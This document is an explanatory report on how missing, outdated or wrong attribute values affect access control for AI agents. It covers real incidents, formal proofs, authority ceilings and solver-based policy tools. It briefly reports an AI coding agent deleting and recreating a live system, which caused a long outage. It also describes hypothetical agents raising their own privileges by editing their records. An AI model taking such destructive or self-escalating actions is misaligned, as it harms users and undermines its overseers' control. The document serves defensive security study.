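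Permission mistakes also last a long time. Organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations that scans had found in outside suppliers' cloud accounts. They needed about a month for missing or poorly secured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. These figures cover only detected faults, and an undetected error, such as a wrong department in a record, could last much longer.

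### Three failures and where the fault lay

Single cases can't establish how often failures happen, but investigators sometimes describe them in enough detail to tell whether the cause was a bad record, a bad rule or a bad grant of access. None of the three best-documented recent failures began with a wrong value in an account's record.

The Department of Homeland Security runs an information network with a restricted section for vetted intelligence staff. In March 2023 a contract developer who did not know the system tried to remove a warning banner about permissions by changing the section's access from a limited group to "everyone". Wainstein (2024) reviewed the department's internal inquiry into the incident in *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*. Over about eight weeks, unauthorised users viewed 439 intelligence products a total of 1,525 times. Of those views, 518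 were by people in the private sector and 46 by non-US citizens.

The fault was in the access grant, so the section would have been open to every user even if all their records had been correct. The harm was smaller than one might expect from the totals, because visitors could not download or save anything, and most of the government employees among them were eligible to apply for access. The department's privacy office judged the impact minimal to low, but the inquiry found that the office had not reviewed any of the products.

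When the inquiry's staff reviewed the documents, they also found mistakes in the labels. Thirteen products named individual Americans, and the staff counted 12 instances in which such a product lacked the proper marking for personal information. Many of the people who wrote the products thought that only sensitive details such as social security numbers counted as personal information, when a name was enough. These labels are attributes of a resource, and they were wrong because people disagreed about what they meant, not because of the developer's change. An access rule that relied on them to protect personal information would have missed most of the documents it was supposed to cover. The sample is tiny and includes only documents that unauthorised people opened.

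In December 2025, an Amazon service that shows customers their cloud spending went down while an engineer was using Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. According to the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it called user error, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless a user configures it otherwise.

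Both accounts can be true, because the role allowed the deletion and Kiro chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't settle how likely a person would have been to try. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. It has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems, which addresses how access is granted.

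In its statement, Amazon did not explain why the role was too broad. A wrong attribute could have put the engineer in the wrong group, or someone could have written an overly broad role years earlier. Without evidence of a wrong attribute, the case counts as a faulty grant. It still illustrates the risk in delegated access, because the engineer apparently did not know how much the role allowed.

Google's outage of June 2025 is the only one of the three caused by blank fields. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's page about the outage, reproduces Google's incident report. Every request to Google's cloud services passes through a system that checks whether the request is authorised and complies with policies such as usage quotas. On 29 May Google added code for extra quota checks. The code could not handle an empty value, but nobody noticed because no policy had yet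 triggered that part of it. On 12 June someone inserted a policy change with unintended blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking program crashed wherever it read the blanks.

The blanks were in the policy, not in anyone's account record, so the faults were in the rule's data and the code that read it. Nobody gained extra access, but legitimate requests failed. Most regions began to recover within 40 minutes, although one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A null can therefore make a program stop working altogether, instead of being treated as true or false.

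Google wrote that it would repair the system by isolating its functions and making them fail open, so that requests could still go through if a check failed. This is sensible for a usage quota, since a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little harm. But if a similar system checked agents' access, failing open would let in an agent with a blank field in its record. Google's report doesn't make clear whether the change covers authorisation as well as quotas.

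Google's engineers were working on the outage within two minutes. At Homeland Security, 55 days passed before a team measuring customer usage noticed that the wrong people were reading the documents. Two cases prove little, but the difference is unsurprising, because people complain when they lose access and seldom do when they have too much. Any collection of incidents will therefore overrepresent failures that block work compared with those that widen access.

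### Surveys and the missing denominator

An organisation deciding how much effort to spend on its agents' permissions would like to know how likely an agent with excess access is to cause harm. Write $E$ for "the agent has access it should not have" and $H$ for "the agent causes harm within a year". The organisation wants $P(H \mid E)$, the probability of harm given excess access. People who study breaches start from the harm and work backwards, so at best they can estimate $P(E \mid H)$. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

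$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

To tell whether excess access makes agents more likely to cause harm, someone has to count the agents that have excess access and have caused no harm, as well as those that have. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 agents cause harm in a year, and that investigators find excess access in 80 of the 100 cases. If 8,000 of the 10,000 agents have excess access, then 1 per cent of them cause harm, as do 1 per cent of the others (20 out of 2,000), so excess access would make no difference. If only 1,000 agents have it, 8 per cent of them cause harm, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the rest.

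A larger collection of breaches doesn't solve this. Verizon puts the random sampling error for its breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but that margin doesn't cover the bias that arises because only some breaches reach its contributors. In an appendix to its 2026 report, Verizon warns against reading a share of breaches as a probability. Ransomware was present in 48 per cent of the breaches, but that doesn't mean an organisation has a 48 per cent chance of a ransomware attack. IBM's yearly study of breach costs has the same limitation, because every organisation in its sample had suffered a breach. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the sample as 602 breaches in 17 industries.

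Investigators may also find excess access more often than it contributes to breaches. After a breach, they check the permissions of the accounts involved, and in a large organisation they will usually find some that nobody needed. Nobody checks accounts that weren't involved in a breach in the same way.

Surveys have an advantage over incident datasets because they can include organisations that have had no breach. But respondents may not know what access their agents have, because inherited permissions and agents' user accounts are easy to miss in Entra. A security manager could honestly but wrongly answer that the company's agents have only the access they need.

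The wording of the question can also change the result a great deal. Almost anyone who has thought about the matter would probably answer yes to "Could any of your agents reach data it does not need?" Many organisations lack the logs to answer "Did an agent read data last year that nobody had approved it to read?", which is about an actual event. A sponsor that sells access-control software has a reason to prefer the first question. With either question, the percentage is a share of organisations. A company in which one agent out of 500 has too much access gives the same answer as one in which all 500 do, so even an accurate survey of this kind would leave $P(E)$ for a single agent unknown.

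## What can be proved when attributes are missing, changed or out of date

Insurers can't yet use audits and surveys to estimate how likely a wrong record is to cause harm. Proofs address the narrower question of how a rule behaves, and they can cover every possible record without needing a sample. But each proof depends on assumptions, and in access control many of those assumptions are about the records.

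### Missing values

A record can contain the value that a rule tests for, a different value or no value. Ordinary logic has only "true" and "false", so a program that uses it has to treat a blank as one or the other. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, gave the blank a value of its own. PTaCL is a language for writing attribute-based rules, with an exact definition of what each test returns. In it, a request $q$ is a set of name-value pairs, and the same name can appear twice, since a person may have two employers or two nationalities. Testing whether attribute $n$ has the value $v$ gives:

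$$[\![(n,v)]\!](q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q \text{ contains } (n,v)\\ \bot & \text{if } q \text{ contains no value for } n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a rule joins two tests with "and", a missing value in either makes the whole result $\bot$, even when the other test fails. Crampton and Morisset chose this so that a mismatch in one attribute could not hide the fact that another is missing. If the rule's author doesn't need an attribute, they can mark its test as optional, which turns $\bot$ into 0.

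Each rule attaches a decision, allow or deny, to a test. The decision applies if the test gives 1, and the rule is irrelevant if it gives 0. If the test gives $\bot$, either could be right, so the decision point keeps both possibilities and may return "allow" and "deny" together.

Missing values matter for security because someone may gain by withholding one. In Crampton and Morisset's example, a company lets its staff read a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor. A person who works for both can read the file by concealing the second job. Crampton and Morisset called this an attribute-hiding attack and believed they were the first to identify it. The same thing can happen without an attacker if a synchronisation job drops the value.

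Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, defined a property that rules out such attacks. A policy $p$ is resistant if, for all requests $q'$ and $q$:

$$q' \subseteq q \ \text{ and } \ [\![p]\!](q')=\{\text{allow}\} \ \Longrightarrow \ [\![p]\!](q)=\{\text{allow}\}$$

If a resistant policy allows a request, it also allows the same request with any further information added. So nobody can turn a refusal into a clear permission by withholding information.

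They illustrate this with a fictional organisation, sponsored by Austria and France, in which nobody may review a document submitted by someone of their own nationality. For an Austrian's document, the organisation could deny Austrians and allow everyone else, or allow the French and deny everyone else.

| Nationalities in the request | Deny Austrians, otherwise allow | Allow French, otherwise deny |
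|---|---|---|
| French | Allow | Allow |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Allow |
| None | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The policies differ only for the dual national. The deny-Austrians policy refuses this person, but if the Austrian entry is lost, the request looks like one from someone who is only French, and the policy allows it. That policy is therefore not resistant. The allow-French policy already gives the dual national access, so they gain nothing if the entry is lost.

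The allow-French policy passes the test, but it doesn't keep all Austrians away from the document. It admits someone who is both French and Austrian, even when their record is complete and correct. No resistant policy could do what the organisation wanted, because it would have to allow "French" and refuse "French and Austrian", which is the same request with information added. The company with the competitor has the same difficulty. An organisation that needs such an exclusion has to secure the data instead, for example by ensuring that the source supplies either all of a person's nationalities or none. With that guarantee, the deny-Austrians policy becomes resistant too.

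If a request states no nationality, the deny-Austrians policy returns both "allow" and "deny", a result called Indeterminate in the rule language XACML. A cautious enforcement point then refuses the request, while a permissive one lets it through because "allow" is among the possibilities. The definition of resistance doesn't count an inconclusive result as permission, so the guarantee holds only with a cautious enforcement point. With a permissive one, even the allow-French policy fails, because it refuses an Austrian who states a nationality but admits one who states none.

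The insurer's rule "employeeType ≠ Agent" has the same form as the deny-Austrians policy. If the field can hold only one value, losing "Agent" leaves it blank, and PTaCL would return an inconclusive result. In Fernando's tests, however, Entra's rule engine returned only true or false. An engine like that never produces an inconclusive result for a later component to refuse. If it counts null as different from "Agent", the rule admits the claims agent when the field is blank.

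### Finding counterexamples and proofs

A single refused request that becomes allowed when a value is removed proves that a policy is not resistant. There are too many possible requests to try them all. The United Nations had 193 members when Griesmayer and Morisset wrote, so there were $2^{193}$ possible combinations of nationalities. Their tool, ATRAP, shortens the search. The deny-Austrians policy mentions only Austria and treats all other nationalities alike, so ATRAP replaces the others with a single placeholder. This leaves four requests: no nationality, Austrian, other, and both Austrian and other.

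ATRAP also only needs to remove one value at a time. If removing several values turns a refusal into permission, then removing them one by one must do so at some step. With $m$ values to consider, counting one placeholder per attribute, ATRAP makes at most $2^m \times m$ comparisons instead of $2^m \times 2^m$. For $m = 20$, that is about 21 million instead of about a trillion. The number still grows exponentially, so a large policy may take too long. For the deny-Austrians policy, ATRAP quickly finds that a person with some other nationality is allowed in, but the same person is refused when "Austrian" is added.

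If the search finds nothing, ATRAP tries to write a proof that Isabelle, a separate proof-checking program, can verify. One of its main methods relies on weak monotonicity. With the three test results ordered $\bot < 0 < 1$, a test is weakly monotonic if removing information from a request never raises its result. A plain test for "Austrian" is weakly monotonic because deleting an entry can turn a match into a mismatch or a blank but can't create a match. Joining such tests with "and" or making them optional preserves the property, but negating them may not. For example, "not Austrian" gives 0 for the dual national and 1 once the Austrian entry is deleted.

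Weakly monotonic tests alone don't make a policy resistant, because the policy can still combine decisions in ways that favor requests with missing information. ATRAP's theorem covers a policy with such tests if it uses at most one of two operations: swapping "allow" with "deny", and denying by default. The allow-French policy only denies by default, so the theorem proves it resistant. The deny-Austrians policy allows by default, which PTaCL expresses by swapping the decisions, denying by default and swapping back. That uses both operations, so the theorem doesn't prove it resistant. An administrator could also write rules within the theorem's limits to ensure that a new policy is resistant.

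Griesmayer and Morisset tried the tool on randomly generated policies. In one set of 300, the search found that 252 (84 per cent) were resistant. The proof generator succeeded for all 957 resistant policies in a set of very small ones, but for only 503 of the 861 resistant policies (58 per cent) in a set of larger ones. A missing proof therefore doesn't mean that a policy is unsafe. Griesmayer and Morisset warn that the 84 per cent is a poor guide to real organisations, because people don't write policies at random. PTaCL's basic tests also cover only exact values, so a rule about ages under 18 has to list every age, and a rule that looks for text inside a name, like the contractor rule mnemonic described, has no practical equivalent.

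For the insurer, the most important limit is that resistance doesn't protect against wrong values. If somebody records an Austrian as French, the allow-French policy lets that person in. If a clerk changes the claims agent's department to Payments, the resistant rule "department = Payments" gives the agent access to the ledger. Resistance doesn't prevent this because its definition compares a request with a larger one that contains it, and neither "Claims" nor "Payments" contains the other. Adding a false value to a true one doesn't violate the definition either. If somebody adds an invented French nationality to an Austrian's record, the Austrian gains access and the policy is still resistant.

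### Changing values

Resistance concerns single decisions, but a record can change while an agent is working, sometimes because of the work itself. Park and Sandhu's usage control model (UCON) treats permission as a decision that continues for as long as the use lasts. According to *Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems* (2021), a UCON system can check permission before or during a use, and can update attributes before, during or after it.

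Suppose the insurer lets its agent open 200 claims files a day. Each file the agent opens adds one to a counter in its record, and the rule requires the counter to be below 200, so the agent's own activity eventually ends its access. Continuous checking also helps with long tasks. If the agent starts a large export at 10:50 and a manager removes the agent from claims work at 11:00, the system can stop the export at the next check.

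However, stopping a use doesn't undo what has already happened. Once the claims agent has sent a letter to a claimant, no later check can recall it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls usage control the closest predecessor of its approach, but notes that the earlier model had no subject that chooses its own operations and no effects in other people's systems.

Letting actions change attributes also makes it harder to predict what an account could eventually do. Suppose the claims agent may edit its own job title, and a membership rule puts every account with the title "Data steward" into a group that can correct department fields. The agent changes its title, joins the group, sets its own department to Payments and opens the ledger. Nobody directly gave it permission to read the ledger, and a reviewer who looked at each rule separately might approve all of them.

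In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general question of whether a particular account can ever acquire a particular right to an object, given the current permissions. They called this the safety problem. Their model is a table with a row for each account and a column for each object, and each cell lists the account's rights to that object. A fixed set of commands can add or remove rights and create or delete accounts and objects, but each command works only if the table already contains the rights that the command requires.

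Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can solve the safety problem for every system of this kind. Their proof shows how to turn any computer program into a set of access-control commands that leak a certain right exactly when the program stops. An algorithm for the safety problem could then tell which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the problem remains undecidable even in monotonic systems, where commands can add rights but can't take anything away.

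This result covers a whole class of systems, so it doesn't show that a particular directory is impossible to analyse. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* contrasts it with a more restricted system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. Harrison and his colleagues had also found decidable cases, including systems whose commands each perform a single basic operation. Thirty years later, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found that the proof of how hard that case is had wrongly assumed such systems were monotonic, and they supplied a corrected proof. As far as they knew, nobody had reported the error before, although the original paper is one of the best known in the field.

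For attributes, the problem is decidable if the accounts are fixed and each field has a finite set of values, because the directory then has finitely many possible states. A program can start from the current state, follow every permitted edit and stop when it finds no new states. Sandhu and colleagues have proved such results for usage control and other attribute models. They have also studied attribute administration, asking which values a given set of administrators can assign to an account.

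The number of possible states can be finite but still very large. With 20 departments, two user types and five employee types, one record has 200 possible states, and ten records together have about $10^{23}$. Practical tools, including those that use logical solvers, must avoid listing them all. Free-text fields are manageable if rules only test them for exact values, because a program can then treat all the values the rules don't mention as one, as ATRAP does with nationalities.

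If an agent can create other agents, each with its own record, the number of states has no limit and the simple argument for decidability fails. The argument works again if there is a cap on how many agents each one can create.

For an agent $x$ and a permission $p$, the insurer's question is whether permitted edits can lead from the current state of the directory, $s_0$, to a state in which the agent's reach includes $p$:

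$$s_0 \to s_1 \to \cdots \to s_k \quad \text{with } p \in R_{s_k}(x)$$

Whether an agent could gain a permission through changes to the records depends heavily on whose edits the analysis counts. If it counts everyone's, the answer is nearly always yes, because some clerk in the personnel office can set the agent's department to Payments. But counting only the agent's own edits misses cases where the agent asks the clerk for a "correction" and the clerk makes it. A reasonable compromise might be to count edits by the agent and by anyone who routinely acts on its requests, and to trust the other administrators. The insurer has to decide whom to trust before any algorithm can help.

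### Outdated values

The analysis of edits assumes that each one takes effect at once. In practice, the application that holds the files often works from a copy of the agent's record. Suppose that the insurer's claims folder requires the department to be Claims, while its investigations archive requires both that department and a special clearance. On one morning, the following happens:

| Time | Event |
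|---|---|
| 08:30 | A colleague saves file A in the claims folder |
| 09:00 | The application copies the agent's department, which is Claims |
| 09:10 | A clerk changes the agent's department to Complaints |
| 09:15 | The security office gives the agent the special clearance |
| 09:20 | A colleague saves file B in the claims folder |
| 09:25 | The application checks the agent's clearance |
| 09:30 | The agent asks for file A, file B and the archive |
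| 10:00 | The application is due to copy the department again |

In the archive example, the application combines attributes from different times. At 09:30 it has a department and a clearance for the agent, each of which was true when checked. But the agent never had both together, because it left Claims five minutes before it received the clearance. *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)* (Lee and Winslett, 2006) studies systems that collect certified attributes over a period. It shows that the most intuitive notion of consistency can fail to provide basic safety, and proposes stricter notions with algorithms that add little overhead. The application would keep the agent out of the archive if it required both attributes to have been true at some single moment, or to be true at the moment of decision. Lee and Winslett argue that the right level of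 consistency depends only on the security needs of whoever is evaluating the policy, so the insurer could require more for the archive than for the staff canteen's menu.

Access to files A and B depends on only one attribute, but the application's copy of it is half an hour old. Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008), in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, accept that some delay is unavoidable and ask which decisions are still safe. In their system, members of a group read encrypted files on their own machines, even offline, and each machine periodically refreshes its copy of the member's attributes from a central server. A simple design that checks only the local copy would allow access to both files on the insurer's timeline, because that copy still shows the agent in Claims.

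Krishnan and colleagues consider file B the more serious mistake. The agent had permission to read file A before 09:10, so the insurer can treat its contents as already disclosed. It never had permission to read file B. Their properties use two conditions. Roughly, $\varphi_1$ means that the last refresh before the request confirmed permission and that no later refresh has contradicted it. $\varphi_2$ means that a refresh after the request, but before the action, confirmed permission. With $\Box$ for "at all times", the two main properties are:

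$$\text{weak stale-safety: } \Box\,(\text{perform} \to \varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2)$$

$$\text{strong stale-safety: } \Box\,(\text{perform} \to \varphi_2)$$

Each also has a "timely" version that limits how old the confirmation can be. The choice decides what the agent gets at 09:30:

| Standard | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy only | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak stale-safety | Allowed | Refused |
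| Weak, with a 15-minute limit | Refused | Refused |
| Strong stale-safety | Refused | Refused |

Weak stale-safety allows the agent to read file A because the 09:00 refresh confirmed that it could. That refresh could not have confirmed anything about file B, which did not exist yet. Under strong stale-safety, the application has to refresh after 09:30, and this refresh reveals the change of department. Krishnan and colleagues made their simple design meet the weak property by adding only one comparison, which checks that the file is older than the last refresh.

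The argument about file A is less convincing for an agent than for a person. The agent may not have read the file before 09:10, even though it could have, and in the remaining 50 minutes it might read every old file in the folder. The design also limits how many times each machine can use its copy before it has to refresh, because a reliable clock may not be available offline. This would help with agents, since a limit of 100 uses restricts a fast agent as tightly as a slow one, while a limit of an hour lets the fast agent do more.

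For changes to data, Krishnan and colleagues recommend the strong property, since other people may act on a bad change before anyone can reverse it. This still leaves a small gap, because if the refresh comes at 09:30:01 and the clerk's edit at 09:30:02, the agent can still act on the old value at 09:30:03. They also explicitly exclude delays in recording real events. If the agent moved to Complaints in March and nobody told the personnel office, every refresh would return the wrong department. The system would satisfy all four properties while the agent kept reading claims files.

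In *Zanzibar* (2019), Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described the system that checks permissions for Google's Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. It stores more than two trillion access lists and keeps copies of them in data centres around the world. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If a data centre checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can see the new material. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

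Always consulting the latest list would prevent this, but every check would require slow communication between continents. Zanzibar instead issues a timestamped token, called a zookie, when someone saves new content, and the application stores the token with the content. Any later check on that content must use an access list at least as recent as the token. If the insurer's application worked this way, file B would carry a token from 09:20. A check at 09:30 could not use the 09:00 list, and any list recent enough would include the removal at 09:10. File A's token would date from 08:30, so a data centre could still use the 09:00 list and let the agent in. The result is the same as under weak stale-safety, although Zanzibar's copies are normally much less than half an hour old.

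The system must also respect the order of changes. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves documents into it that inherit the folder's access list. If a server checks Bob's access using Charlie's change but not Alice's, Bob can open the documents. Zanzibar prevents this by giving each change a timestamp that respects the order of cause and effect, and by evaluating each check against data from a single point in time. This protection depends on applications requesting and storing the tokens that carry these timestamps. It begins only when a removal reaches Zanzibar, so it doesn't cover delays in the personnel office or in updating a dynamic group.

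### A fixed ceiling for an agent that changes

An agent can change even when its directory record doesn't. It may gain a tool, save instructions in its memory or run on a new model, while the permissions that someone approved for the earlier version remain. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each grant of authority should fix an upper limit, $B$, which nothing the agent does can raise. Below it, the agent's active authority can shrink freely and can grow only when specified evidence supports this. If the system proposes authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent receives only the part that lies within the ceiling:

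$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Zhang and Zhang are concerned with changes in agents, but the same intersection also limits the effects of errors in records. Suppose the insurer's ceiling for its agent allows only reading claims files and drafting letters. A clerk mistypes the agent's department as Payments, so the dynamic groups would now give the agent the ledger instead of the claims files. The ledger is outside the ceiling, so the agent doesn't get it. The agent still loses the claims files, and somebody will probably notice that its work has stopped. The ceiling also blocks the staff intranet, even though a correct record had given the agent access to it.

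Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected action can have effects outside the ceilings that users have issued. For an action $a$ in state $S_t$, the proof is a chain of inclusions:

$$\text{Eff}(S_t,a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

What the action does, $\text{Eff}$, lies within what the monitor treats as the request, $\text{Req}$, which lies within the active authority, which lies within the ceiling. The action's effects therefore stay within the ceiling. The mathematics is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. Every protected action has to pass through a monitor that the agent can't alter, and any authority the agent passes on has to stay under a ceiling too. The monitor also has to account for everything an action might do. If a tool called "draft letter" also uploads the draft to an outside service, and the monitor doesn't account for the upload,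 the first inclusion is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

The ceiling's wording and the set of files it covers both have to stay fixed. If the insurer defines the ceiling as "all files labelled Claims", anyone who relabels a payment file "Claims" has in effect raised it. A list of particular folders would be safer, but someone would have to update it whenever the agent's work changed.

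An agent can stay under the ceiling and no longer be the one somebody approved. Each grant therefore also lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid, which Zhang and Zhang call a transition envelope. If the insurer's grant doesn't allow for a change of model, replacing the model suspends the grant, even if the agent requests nothing new. The envelope can also cover changes in the task, such as when the claims agent moves from drafting letters to sending them. Its model, tools and record may all stay the same, but its mistakes now reach claimants.

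An agent's successes can justify giving it more of the authority below the ceiling, but they can't raise the ceiling. Otherwise the agent could help decide its own privileges by producing favourable test results. Someone still has to set the ceiling, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. They also say they have not measured how often authority drifts in practice or what their controls would cost. An insurer can therefore work out what a ceiling would guarantee, but not how often it would make a difference.

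### Rejecting actions approved under an older version

A ceiling doesn't deal with timing. An agent may get permission for an action within the ceiling, queue the action and lose the permission before the action takes place. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this with a version number, the authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority expands or shrinks.

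In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which advances the epoch to 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved would execute it, but an enforcement point that compares the epoch numbers rejects it. The agent then has to request approval again under the lower limit. A system that checked only for policy changes would miss the problem, because nobody has edited a policy.

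The same check would work for the insurer. If its agent queued a letter at 09:05 and the change of department at 09:10 reduced the agent's authority, the mail system would reject the letter. The epoch number shows that authority has changed, but not whether the change was right. If a clerk opened the ledger to the agent by mistake, the epoch would advance just as it would for a correction, and the agent could then request access under the new number.

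Some approvals can also lapse without affecting the agent's general authority. If a manager withdraws consent for one particular letter, the epoch stays at 41. Shajari adds an optional second version number for such cases, which covers the conditions behind individual actions.

The enforcement point has to compare the numbers where the action takes effect, because they could change after an earlier check. It also has to prevent any change between the comparison and the action. Shajari tested whether a local gateway in front of a simulated broker rejected outdated orders, but did not evaluate the stronger guarantees that a real broker's system would have to provide. The method also depends on the system detecting changes. If nobody records the claims agent's move to Complaints, the epoch remains at 41 and the mail system accepts the letter.

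## What policy-analysis tools check and what they assume

The theorems about missing and outdated values cover whole classes of rules, but an insurer also needs to check its own rules, such as whether any of them could let an agent open the payment ledger. Policy-analysis tools translate an organisation's rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Analysts can use most of these tools to answer many questions about the same rules, but ATRAP looks for only one kind of flaw.

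### Turning a rule into a question

Two of the insurer's rules are enough to show the method: "department = Payments", which grants the ledger, and "employeeType ≠ Agent", which grants the customer identity documents. In the translation, department and employeeType become unknowns that can hold any text. The question "Can an account marked as an agent read the ledger?" becomes a search for values that meet two conditions together. In SMT-LIB, an input language that many solvers share, it looks like this:

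```
(declare-const department String)
(declare-const employeeType String)
(assert (= employeeType "Agent"))    ; the account is marked as an agent
(assert (= department "Payments"))   ; the ledger rule lets it in
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns `sat` ("satisfiable") with department = "Payments" and employeeType = "Agent", the only values that satisfy the constraints. These values are a counterexample to the claim that no agent can read the ledger.

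To check the rule for the identity documents, the insurer replaces the second condition with `(not (= employeeType "Agent"))`. The two conditions now contradict each other, so the solver returns `unsat`. This proves that no record marked "Agent" can satisfy the rule, whatever its other fields contain, whereas a test would cover only the records tried.

The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because the question was about accounts marked as agents. The claims agent gets the identity documents when somebody types "AI Agent", and such an account isn't marked "Agent". To cover that case, the insurer needs another unknown, say isAgent, which is true if the account really belongs to an agent:

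$$\text{isAgent} \;\land\; \text{employeeType} \neq \text{"Agent"}$$

The solver now returns `sat`. It can set employeeType to any text except "Agent", because the formula doesn't connect that field to what the account actually is.

An `unsat` answer can also be vacuous, because the analyst's assumptions rule out every account in question. If an analyst specifies that employeeType is always "Employee", "Contractor" or "agent", with a lowercase "a", no record can be marked "Agent". The solver then returns `unsat` for every question about such accounts, including the one about the ledger. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) identifies the same kind of failure in lists of forbidden requests that people derive from written policies. Nobody seems to have previously measured how often such lists are correct. An easy precaution is to check first whether the solver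 can find any agent account at all.

### Comparing policies and counting requests

Margrave, a tool from 2005, compares two versions of a policy and finds requests whose outcome differs between them. It does this by turning the rules into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that ends in outcomes such as "permit" and "deny". *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a newer language that Amazon Web Services developed, reports that Margrave handles a limited part of the rule language XACML.

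In *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, AWS describes its toolkit for comparing Cedar policies in a similar way. The toolkit reports whether a new set of policies is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other doesn't. It also finds rules that can never apply and permissions that a prohibition always cancels.

People easily misread such changes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old rule did not allow. The tool reports the new version as more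 permissive.

The comparison can't detect a change in a record, because the rules stay the same. To notice that a clerk has moved the claims agent to Payments, the insurer has to compare each group's members before and after the change.

Zelkova, which AWS engineers presented in 2018, analyses the policies that control access to AWS's own cloud services. Its main question is whether one policy is broader than another. If $P$ is the policy under review and $Q$ is a reference policy, the solver looks for a request $q$ that only $P$ allows:

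$$P(q) \land \lnot Q(q)$$

An `unsat` answer means that $P$ allows nothing beyond $Q$. The insurer could write its authority ceiling as $Q$ and run the check whenever somebody edits the rules. Shajari defines authority ceilings by the same kind of containment and notes that two authorities can each allow something the other doesn't. For example, when the claims agent moves to Payments, it gains access to the ledger and loses access to the claims files. A tool that only looks for strictly broader access would miss this change, but the formula above would catch it.

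Zelkova is still in use as an internal AWS service, according to *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025). Customers get this kind of analysis through IAM Access Analyzer, which checks their policies as they write them. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer* explains that the tool gives security warnings about overly permissive access and reports errors that stop a policy from working. Customers can also run custom checks, including one that tests whether a policy grants particular access, which is close to the insurer's question about the ledger. In July 2024, AWS added a custom check for public access to a resource.

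Microsoft's customers have fewer such tools. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* found that researchers had given Azure little attention compared with AWS, and no solver-based tool seems to cover Entra's membership rules. An insurer on Entra could translate the rules by hand, but a small mistake could make the solver's result wrong. For example, if the translation treated null as equal to empty text, which Entra doesn't, the solver would report that the condition `-eq ""` selects human staff.

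Some tools measure how much a policy allows. Quacky, from 2022, counts the requests that satisfy a policy's formula. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) explains how to compare two policies by counting the requests that only the first allows, $|P_1 \land \lnot P_2|$, and then those that only the second allows.

The rule "department = Payments" matches 10 of the insurer's 200 possible combinations of department, user type and employee type, while "employeeType ≠ Agent" matches 160. Counting matches therefore draws attention to broad exclusion rules even if nobody thought to ask about them. But the count covers possible combinations rather than actual employees, so the 10 that match the ledger rule could describe 3,000 employees or none. It also gives every combination equal weight, although one that lets an agent into the ledger may matter more than a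 hundred that let people into the intranet.

NIST's Access Control Policy Tool combines a solver-like search with testing. An author enters the rules and the properties they should have, and the tool looks for violations and generates test requests that cover combinations of attribute values. For the insurer's three fields, 100 tests can include every pair of values, including Payments with Agent, so they would expose the problem with the ledger. They could still miss a mistake that appears only with one particular combination of all three values. The insurer can run the tests on the real system, so they can reveal errors in the translation, whereas a solver's results depend on the translation being correct.

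### How Cedar handles schemas and missing values

Among these tools, Cedar has the most informative published evaluation. Its designers limited what rules can express so that a solver can always settle questions about them. For the standard comparisons, the translation of rules into the solver's logic is sound, meaning that any property the tool verifies holds for every request and every set of records that the rules' schema allows. It is also complete, meaning that every violation the tool reports can occur. Cutler and colleagues had proved this by hand when they published their paper in 2024, and AWS has since released proofs that a computer can check.

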